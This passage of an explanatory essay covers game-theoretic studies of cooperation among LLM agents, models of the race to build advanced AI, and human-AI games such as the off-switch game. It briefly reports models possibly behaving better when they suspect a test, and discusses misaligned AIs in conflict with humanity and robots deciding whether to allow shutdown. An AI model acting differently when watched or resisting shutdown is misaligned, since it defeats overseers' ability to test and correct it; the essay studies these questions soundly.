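A story can also include people whom the payoff table leaves out. In one dilemma, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals, and each would gain by rushing patients through consent while the other stays strict. A model that recommends staying strict may be protecting the patients rather than cooperating with the other psychiatrist. If it gives the patients enough weight, staying strict is its best move whatever the other psychiatrist does, so for that model the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that it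 would cooperate when only the other player stands to gain.

Instructions, as well as stories, affect how agents play. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. In the Nash equilibrium of the two-player version, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half the resource and earns 0.9.

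Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round ended up at the equilibrium. Those told to maximize their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. Others were told that lower bids would benefit everyone and were advised to signal, match low bids and punish high ones. These agents reached the best joint outcome, but the prompt had supplied most of the strategy. They also needed to see one another's bids. Larger groups that saw only the total did not get close to the best outcome.

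*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* reported the influence of stories as early as 2023. GPT-3.5 changed its play when the story changed but not when the game did. GPT-4 responded mainly to the game, although it seemed to sort the games into only two kinds. Many deployed agents will have both a realistic context and an instruction to serve one user. Neither Cobben's nor Tewolde's main test combined the two, so neither test's cooperation rate is a safe prediction for such an agent.

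### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues did not try to make the models kinder. They added rules that give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate:

- *Repetition* kept the same players together, with an 80 percent chance of another round and a record of the last three.
- *Reputation* gave each player new partners every round and showed how those partners had recently played. A second version also showed how the partners' earlier partners had played.
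- *Mediation* let players hand their move to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else hands over their move too.
- *Contracts* let players agree on payments to each other that depended on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. All four mechanisms can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and in theory simple strategies are enough. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, so each mechanism turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

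The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero means everyone defects, and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after the researchers simulated replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
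| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection has opposite effects on cooperation with and without a mechanism. In the plain dilemmas, GPT-4o occasionally cooperated and scored lower as a result, so it died out and everyone's payoffs fell. With a mechanism, the models that cooperated reliably earned more and displaced the rest. But the near-perfect results may depend on the starting mix of models, as they would in any stag hunt, and these populations started with several that could already cooperate.

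Cooperation fell most when partners changed. With a fixed partner and an 80 percent chance of another round, grim trigger is worth playing in this prisoner's dilemma if there is just a 25 percent chance that the partner will play it too. Reputation should be able to replace a fixed partner, but the models used it badly. They sensibly defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the last round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which gives nobody a reason to build a good reputation.

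People may respond better than the models to rewards that come through third parties. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to give more under such rewards than when partners repaid each other directly. The people and the models played different games, so the comparison is loose. Both seem to prefer simple records. The models cooperated less when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

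Varying the chance of another round (the "shadow of the future") from 70 to 90 percent had little effect on the models' cooperation when partners were fixed. In the reputation setting, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Experienced human players cooperate much more when another round is more likely.

Contracts reintroduced the bargaining problem, since a mechanism can secure cooperation and still give some agents much better terms than others. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, averaged 114 percent of what it would have gained from mutual cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent, although its results varied widely between games. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

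### How a promise to swerve causes crashes

Cobben and colleagues also tested contracts and found them the least useful of five remedies, but "contract" meant something different in each study. In *CoopEval*, both players accepted payments that changed the game. In the stories, the model read a few added sentences saying that the other side had signed a binding agreement to make the cooperative move.

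The value of that assurance depends on the game. It can secure cooperation in a stag hunt and changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it gives the other player a reason to drive straight on. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent when each side learned that the other had contracted to swerve, and to 26 percent when the other side only stated its intention to swerve in a private message.

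Each model's reply was reasonable given what it had read, but the drivers crashed because both had received the same assurance. The 38 percent shows what can happen when each side acts on the other's promise and ignores its own. It does not measure what enforceable agreements would do, because a real contract would have held the drivers to their promises.

Averaged over the games and the six models, contracts raised the success rate by 3 percentage points from a baseline of 62 percent, while a mediator raised it by 31 points. The mediator privately recommended the cooperative move, calling it the best balance between the organization's interests and the stability of the whole system. In the correlated equilibria described earlier, each player does best to follow the mediator's advice. Advice to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can't meet that condition, because a player always gains by ignoring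 it. The improvement in that game therefore comes from models deferring to a respected adviser, and an agent ordered to win might not defer.

A complicated remedy can also be worse than a simple one. When Tewolde and colleagues tried their mechanisms on a stag hunt, only contracts failed to solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B. Those models may have found the payments too hard to reason about.

### Signals of similarity

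Two AI agents may run on the same model, which gives them a reason to cooperate that human strangers lack. If both are certain to choose alike, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because each agent's choice is evidence of the other's, but causal decision theorists reject it because neither choice causes the other.

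In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma with a score for how similar the two players were. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, defected completely at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and still cooperated fully at 100 percent.

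In some of their written reasoning, the models treat the score as the probability *b* that the other player will make the same move. If the other player otherwise defects, then with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating yields 2*b* and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. In a few cases, a model assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite move. Defecting then yields *b* + 3(1 − *b*), so cooperating is better only when *b* is above three quarters.

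Not every model followed this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the score was 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when the score was 80 percent, but not at all when it was 100 percent. Scores had little effect in a dilemma with more than two players. In the stag hunt and chicken, they mattered mostly when they were low.

The models were also bad at judging which scores to trust. Kundu and colleagues told them that some scores came from comparing coin tosses or dice rolls, which have nothing to do with how anyone plays. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Someone could exploit such agents by inventing a high score and then defecting.

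Real measurements of similarity gave mixed results. Scores based on models' answers to questions about morality or personality led to about 72 percent of the possible gain, close to what mediation achieved in *CoopEval*. Scores based on a hard academic exam led to about 2 percent, because the models' answers differed so much. When the models judged how similar they were to each other, they achieved 40 to 80 percent of the possible gain, depending on the questions and on what they saw of each other's answers.

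### Repeated play, across developers and against people

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The moves had neutral labels, such as J and F, and most games lasted ten rounds, which the models were told in advance. In the cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates varied much less, from 62 to 85 percent.

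Part of the gap in cooperation may come from differences between opponents. The nine strongest models played only against scripted strategies such as tit for tat, and only once in each condition, while the others also played against each other. But the gap remains in rounds after the opponent had cooperated. In those rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 percent. After a defection, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated less than 5 percent of the time, so it played much like tit for tat. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after cooperation (14 percent of rounds) than after defection (22 percent), the reverse of reciprocity.

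Cooperation rates also changed between model generations, but not in a consistent direction. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3.

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57 percent of last rounds, while people usually cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of them.

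Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that they may not be reasoning backwards from the end. Cobben's results count against the first explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always defected in single dilemmas presented as bare tables without a story, and a last round has the same incentives as a single dilemma. The nine earlier rounds with a partner, or the different wording, must have made the difference.

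Whether AI models cooperate more than people depends on the model. In single prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 studies and found that models generally cooperated more than people, with GPT-3.5 at 65 percent. Most of those models were old, but recent models given only the payoffs cooperate far less than people do.

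### Learning to take turns

People often take turns in a repeated battle of the sexes, but GPT-4, as noted earlier, did not. In the version that Elif Akata and colleagues used in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (published in final form in 2025), when both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it scored 10 and the other scored 7. When they chose different options, both scored 0.

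GPT-4 always chose its own favourite option when playing a partner programmed to alternate. They matched half the time, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points per round and its partner averaged 3.5. If they had taken turns, each would have averaged 8.5.

GPT-4 could predict the pattern in its partner's moves but didn't act on the prediction. When the researchers asked it for its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, and from the third when it was only watching the game. Asking it to make this prediction before choosing its own move improved coordination, including with human players.

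A small change of wording also helped in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had defected once, but it began to do so when told that the partner sometimes made mistakes. People respond similarly to the same information.

Later models varied in how well they coordinated. In *FAIRGAME*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well from the first round of a repeated battle of the sexes, while GPT-4o tended to start with mismatches and reached moderate coordination by the end.

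### What scripted games cannot show about deployed agents

The models Cobben tested advised someone else, and did not have to carry out the advice, bear the consequences or face the same party again. Each story offered two moves and described all the consequences, and the two sides were in equivalent positions. A deployed purchasing agent, by contrast, might have to discover what its supplier wants, invent its own offers and decide whether to trust a reply. A test of a single choice between two moves could not have shown how the agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI would behave together.

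Models may also treat famous games differently from unfamiliar ones. Teo argues that models can retrieve the standard solutions from their training text without working them out. Tewolde and colleagues likewise suspect that familiarity partly explains why their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash could name the right game for 97 percent of Cobben's scenarios. If every model switches to defection when the story is removed, that may be partly because they recognize a textbook exercise and give the textbook answer. The switch would then be weaker evidence of how they would act in an unfamiliar conflict with the same incentives.

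Models might also behave better because they suspect a test. Cobben and colleagues searched 2,666 samples of reasoning for signs that a model had recognized the test and changed its behaviour, and found 9. This is reassuring, but a model may not write down its suspicion. The researchers could also read only a summary of the reasoning for half of the ten models.

None of these studies used a model released since mid-2026 as a player. Affonso found swings between model generations, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models play like their predecessors, even when they come from the same developer. A company that replaces the model behind a negotiating agent may change how often the agent cooperates, even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

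## Which game describes the race to build advanced AI?

Developers often say they keep building systems they consider dangerous because a rival would carry on if they stopped. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. But the danger can make it a different game, and which game depends on how many racers it takes to cause a disaster.

### How a shared disaster changes the dilemma

The numbers here are only illustrative. Two developers face the base dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting means racing, and cooperating means developing cautiously. Racing can also cause a disaster that harms both developers equally. The expected harm to each (the probability times the damage) is *x*, which is more than 1.

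| What brings the risk | T | R | P | S | Payoffs if *x* is 1.5 | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One racer is enough | 3 − *x* | 2 | 1 − *x* | −*x* | 1.5, 2, −0.5, −1.5 | Stag hunt |
| Only a two-sided race | 3 | 2 | 1 − *x* | 0 | 3, 2, −0.5, 0 | Chicken |
| Each racer adds *x* | 3 − *x* | 2 | 1 − 2*x* | −*x* | 1.5, 2, −2, −1.5 | Caution is dominant |

If one reckless developer is enough to create the full risk, racing alone yields less than mutual caution. But once a rival is racing, joining in adds no risk and still gains a point, so the game is a stag hunt. If the risk arises only when both race, because each cuts safety testing to keep up with the other, racing alone still yields 3 but joining a race brings on the disaster, so the game is chicken. If each racer adds its own risk, a developer that races always gains 1 point and loses *x*, so caution is the best choice whatever the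 other developer does.

When *x* is below 1, all three cases remain prisoner's dilemmas. When *x* is above 1, a developer in the stag hunt should be cautious only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious too is at least 1/*x*. That threshold is 67 percent when *x* is 1.5 and 20 percent when *x* is 5. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, each developer races with probability 1/*x*, so both race 44 percent of the time when *x* is 1.5 and 4 percent of the time when *x* is 5.

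The variable *x* includes only harm that the developers themselves care about. Two companies that ignore the harm to everyone else can be in a prisoner's dilemma, or even a deadlock, when counting that harm would have raised *x* enough to make them cautious.

### Is racing best whatever the rival does?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a state a few months behind on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work) might stay behind permanently. He thought any treaty would be unstable because each side could gain so much by breaking it. Hunter Ash, who also defends racing, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a state can build without using. People who fear superintelligence believe that building it is the same as using it, and in that case a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that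 deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post that quotes both men, replies with a simple model. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses as much, unless the winner loses control of its system, which costs each side *D*. Let *q* be the probability of losing control. Racing against a rival that has paused yields (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so a mutual pause is an equilibrium when

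*q* ≥ *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The required risk is 50 percent only if disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good. According to the post, it is reasonable to think disaster is at least 9 times as bad, which lowers the required risk to 10 percent or less. It cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more.

That is enough to make a pause an equilibrium but not to make it safe to rely on. At exactly 10 percent, a side should pause only if it is certain that the other will. The last column applies the test for risk dominance to the post's model:

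| Disaster compared with victory | A pause is an equilibrium at | A pause is risk-dominant at |
|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% | 67% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 18% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 2% |

According to the post, the stag hunt never turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing would be. This is correct, but the worse losing is, the more the players need to trust each other. If disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good and the risk of it is 20 percent, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to pause. That figure rises to 62 percent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind is therefore a reason to demand better evidence of a rival's restraint, though not a reason to race against a rival that is known to have stopped.

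One commenter questioned the ratio. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value victory almost as much as they fear disaster, and would then accept a much larger risk.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to come first, while a cautious country has only a probability *y* of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

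(0.5 − *y*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt when the inequality is reversed. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *y* is 25 percent. Accelerating alone then gains 2 before the shared cost, so the game changes when *c* passes 2. This is the illustration's first case on a different scale. The model assumes that one accelerating country brings the full cost, and the researchers acknowledge that the game would change if a second one added to it.

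They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates might win before its rival can respond, so the threat of retaliation deters less as AGI gets closer. With the same figures and *c* at 1, a single round is a dilemma. Suppose that, while they wait, mutual caution earns each country 0.2 more per round than a mutual race, and accelerating alone earns another 0.2 on top of that. Under grim trigger, caution is then an equilibrium only if AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any given round, so an agreement that works years before AGI may fail in the last few months.

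### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that motivate a race to artificial superintelligence also make the race dangerous. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage and if states understand this. But a rival that understands it will see the project as a threat to its survival, and may attack before the project is finished. Losing control of a system able to overwhelm any army would also be catastrophic. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge would gain enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer that they all hold back, and will race only if they expect others to. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt.

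The payoffs in their example are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The printed matrix has to be read with Column's payoff first, since otherwise restraint would be a dominant strategy. At these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same, which supports their claim that verification does not need to be near perfect.

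Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The difference between 11 and 90 percent comes from the examples' different assumptions about victory and the danger of war. Neither set of numbers is based on measurements.

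Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to the fact that inspections which reveal enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on this research but think superintelligence is a favourable case for verification, because it would require enormous data centres that outsiders can observe and that states can keep separate from military computing. They grant that this would change if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites or with much less computing power.

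*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that racing is a dominant strategy. It argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than its defenders expect. In the illustration's terms, the developers do not choose independently, so one developer's decision to race can rule out the outcome in which it races alone.

### When safety is a matter of degree

Real developers choose how much safety work to do as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams, each with a capability between 0 and μ, that choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that it avoids disaster. If it does, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it doesn't, every team gets 0.

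With μ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The first case is a dilemma. Two teams that took full precautions would average 0.5 each, but either could gain by cutting safety slightly. In equilibrium, each averages 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, merging teams and favouring research where taking fewer precautions brings little advantage.

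The most surprising result of Armstrong's model is that the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows its capabilities can tell when it needs to take risks to win. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite in their model of two firms that can change speed at any time. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that choose repeatedly can use it to detect cheating. An agreement would therefore benefit more from ongoing inspections than from a single exchange of data about who is ahead.

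*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, is less formal. It lists five factors that make cooperation between companies more likely. One is trust, and the other four each correspond to a payoff: a larger shared gain from cooperating (R), less to lose by cooperating alone (S), less to gain by exploiting a cooperator (T), and a greater shared loss if nobody cooperates (P). Lowering T can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but lowering P far enough turns it into chicken.

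The Anh Han and colleagues have built evolutionary models in which developers copy their more successful rivals. In a 2021 paper, they found that punishing unsafe developers can make a race safer but can also suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewarding safe developers avoids this problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a laboratory version by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round, for about nine rounds on average. Unsafe development brings a company closer to a prize, but each time it also raises the company's chance of losing everything it has earned.

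*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points out that a single round of this game is a deadlock, since two unsafe companies earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two companies that always play safe can expect 59 each. Two that never do can expect 68 each if they survive, so both would be better off playing safe once the risk exceeds about 13 percent. People in the experiment took more risks when they were behind. However, each company's risk falls only on itself, so the game leaves out the harm that a reckless developer does to a careful one. If a disaster hurt only the racer in the opening illustration, caution would be dominant for any *x* above 1.

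### Leaders and followers

A pause does not look the same to a developer that is ahead and one that is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that can each pause, which makes development completely safe, or race, which makes it 85 percent safe but improves the chance of winning. *C* is the cost of losing control, measured in units of the value of a safe victory. For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give:

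| | Racing is best whatever the other does | Each does best to copy the other | Pausing is best whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30 percent | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but capability predicts the winner less well | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

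The same two states can therefore be in a race that neither will leave, a stag hunt, or a game where both pause unprompted, depending on how bad they think a loss of control would be.

Now suppose that one state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once *C* exceeds about 1.4, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The follower races whatever the leader does until *C* reaches 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which the paper calls "subversion". Assuring the follower that the leader has paused won't help, since the follower would race anyway. Sharing the benefits would help, because if the loser is sure to get 30 percent of the value of victory, the follower is willing to pause with the leader from a *C* of about 2.2.

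Fudenberg and Koh's firms also behave differently when one is ahead. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster rises as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that has run far enough ahead stops and waits, while the follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up. A follower that does not slow down is therefore not necessarily breaking the arrangement. The firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society.

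### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to lower the reward for racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. In the base dilemma, if successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with nothing, a state no longer gains by racing alone once the chance that sabotage succeeds exceeds one third.

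The threat works only if the rival would rather attack than let the racer win, even though the attack could start a war. As in chicken, carrying out the threat could hurt both sides. Sabotage also has to come before the racer finishes but after its intentions are clear, and the two sides may disagree about when that is. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the race, suggested changes he thought the proposal needed to meet the conditions for deterrence.

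Katzke and Futerman had already described the same threat as one of the main dangers of racing. A state might wrongly expect a limited attack to stay limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Deterrence turns the dilemma into a game where restraint is the better choice if it succeeds, but if it fails, the parties get a war in addition to the disaster of a race.

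### What developers and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued similarly in September that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026) wrote in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the proposals depended on companies acting together and on some regulation, and listed global competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. In December, Amodei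 said he would support a pause only if it was global and verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

If these statements are sincere, the people who made them prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which rules out deadlock. Amodei's condition also suggests that he would rather race than hold back while China races, which counts against chicken. But both preferences fit the prisoner's dilemma as well as the stag hunt. Those two games differ in whether a developer would still hold back if it could race undetected, and public statements cannot settle that.

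A developer's position in the race may also influence what it proposes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning and preparing to go public. A freeze would preserve its lead. Amodei may still have been sincere, since in the models above the leader is the first to find a pause worthwhile. But even if all developers want to slow down, they may disagree about when to start and what each should give up.

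Besides endorsing a slower pace, OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts, Huamani and Chan reported, although Anthropic was still preparing its own share sale. Waiting may cost OpenAI money it could have raised. But a company can delay selling shares without slowing its research, so the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop developing more capable models if its competitors did not.

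Britain has proposed a forum where states could reach an agreement on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced on November 30 that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports his view that AI able to improve itself had "come a lot closer in recent months". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says his proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Reporting and checks suit a stag hunt because they address distrust, which is the main obstacle to cooperation in that game. In a prisoner's dilemma they would help only if someone also penalized developers caught breaking the agreement. The Compact is so far only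 one government's proposal, and it isn't evidence of what China or the United States would accept.

### Pausing first, on conditions

Developers who say they will slow down if others do can all end up waiting for someone else to start. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could pause its capabilities research first, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. The company could define the pause to fit its own teams and adjust the definition as others joined.

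The illustration's stag hunt shows why this might be worth trying. With *x* at 1.5, a mutual race gives each developer −0.5, mutual caution gives 2 and holding back alone gives −1.5. If a pause lasts a tenth of the race and sets a developer back a tenth as much as holding back throughout, it is worthwhile if the rival's chance of following is above about 4 percent. But if a few months' delay means losing permanently, as Aschenbrenner believes, a short pause is nearly as damaging as a long one.

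If one developer pauses in a prisoner's dilemma, its rival keeps racing and the pause provides only information. In chicken, the pause does harm, because a developer that sees its rival stop has more reason to race. Promises to swerve backfired in the same way in the tests by Cobben and colleagues.

The writer Scott Alexander had argued against unilateral pauses, and the debate was partly about whether companies would more readily promise to pause if others did than to pause alone. Irving thinks the conditional promise has its own difficulty, because a company that makes it must later judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have met the condition, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

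### What each reading recommends, and the cost of a mistake

| If the race is | The main remedy is | If this reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner's dilemma | Penalties that someone can enforce; failing that, racing | Developers who would have held back race against each other |
| A stag hunt | Verification and assurance, or a visible first move | The cautious side falls behind a rival that never meant to stop |
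| Chicken | Crisis communication, a mediator, and no irreversible commitments | Each side waits for a rival that will never yield |
| A bargaining problem | Terms that settle what to limit, when, and who shares the benefits | Talks about terms use up time while someone races |
| A game where caution is dominant | Sharing evidence of the danger | Nobody has prepared checks or penalties when a developer races |

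In the illustration, mistaken distrust leads to a larger loss than mistaken trust. Two developers who mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma both race, and each loses 1 + *x* compared with mutual caution. A developer that holds back while its rival races loses 1 compared with racing. This comparison favours caution only if falling behind is as mild as the illustration assumes. For a state that expects a victorious rival to dominate it permanently, the loss from falling behind would be far larger than 1.

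Some mistakes about which game is being played are also self-fulfilling. A government that believes its rival will race whatever happens has no reason to negotiate, and by racing it gives the rival good reason to race too. Both can then cite the resulting race as proof that they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

The race can also change from one game to another over time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative dangers to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A race that starts as a dilemma may therefore become a stag hunt as systems grow more dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems, rather than being a roll of the dice with set odds. Better safety methods lower *x*, which makes a race less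 deadly but can also turn a stag hunt back into a dilemma.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures that don't depend on knowing which game describes the race. It proposes that the United States make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military uses of AI, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Such preparations reduce the harm to a country that holds back while a rival races, so it can better withstand trusting a rival by mistake. They offer much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

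## Which game, if any, describes relations between humans and AI systems?

Models of the race treat AI as something developers build. But an AI system that pursues goals and anticipates how people will respond is a player too. Four models describe its relations with people, and they fit different situations:

| Model | Players | Payoffs | Recommendation | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | One person and one AI | The same for both, but only the person knows them | Keep the AI unsure of its goal | It may be confident and wrong |
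| Conflict | Humanity and misaligned AIs | A prisoner's dilemma | Give AIs legal rights | They may outgrow the need to trade |
| Deals | A developer and a suspect AI | A gain to divide, if each trusts the other | Pay the AI to cooperate | Neither side can trust the other |
| Many to many | Many users and their AIs | As varied as the users' interests | Test and govern AIs as groups | Existing institutions may be enough |

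The formal work is thin. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a follow-up to the second model, found almost no game theory about humans and AGI.

### An assistant that doesn't know what the person wants

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, also called an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The robot has to learn this, partly by watching the person. Their interests never conflict, so they can fail only through ignorance or error.

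*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines whether a robot would let a person switch it off when it is unsure how much an action is worth to that person. The robot can act without asking the person, for a payoff of *U*, the action's worth to the person, or shut itself down, for a payoff of 0. It can also wait and let the person choose between allowing the action and switching the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which draws *U* at random and reveals it only to the person.

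Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting yields 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows a good action and stops a bad one, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains an average of 4 by leaving the switch alone.

People make mistakes, however. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and *e* the probability that the person makes the wrong choice. Waiting then yields 10(*p* − *e*), and acting yields 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting is better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the robot's probability that the action is bad.

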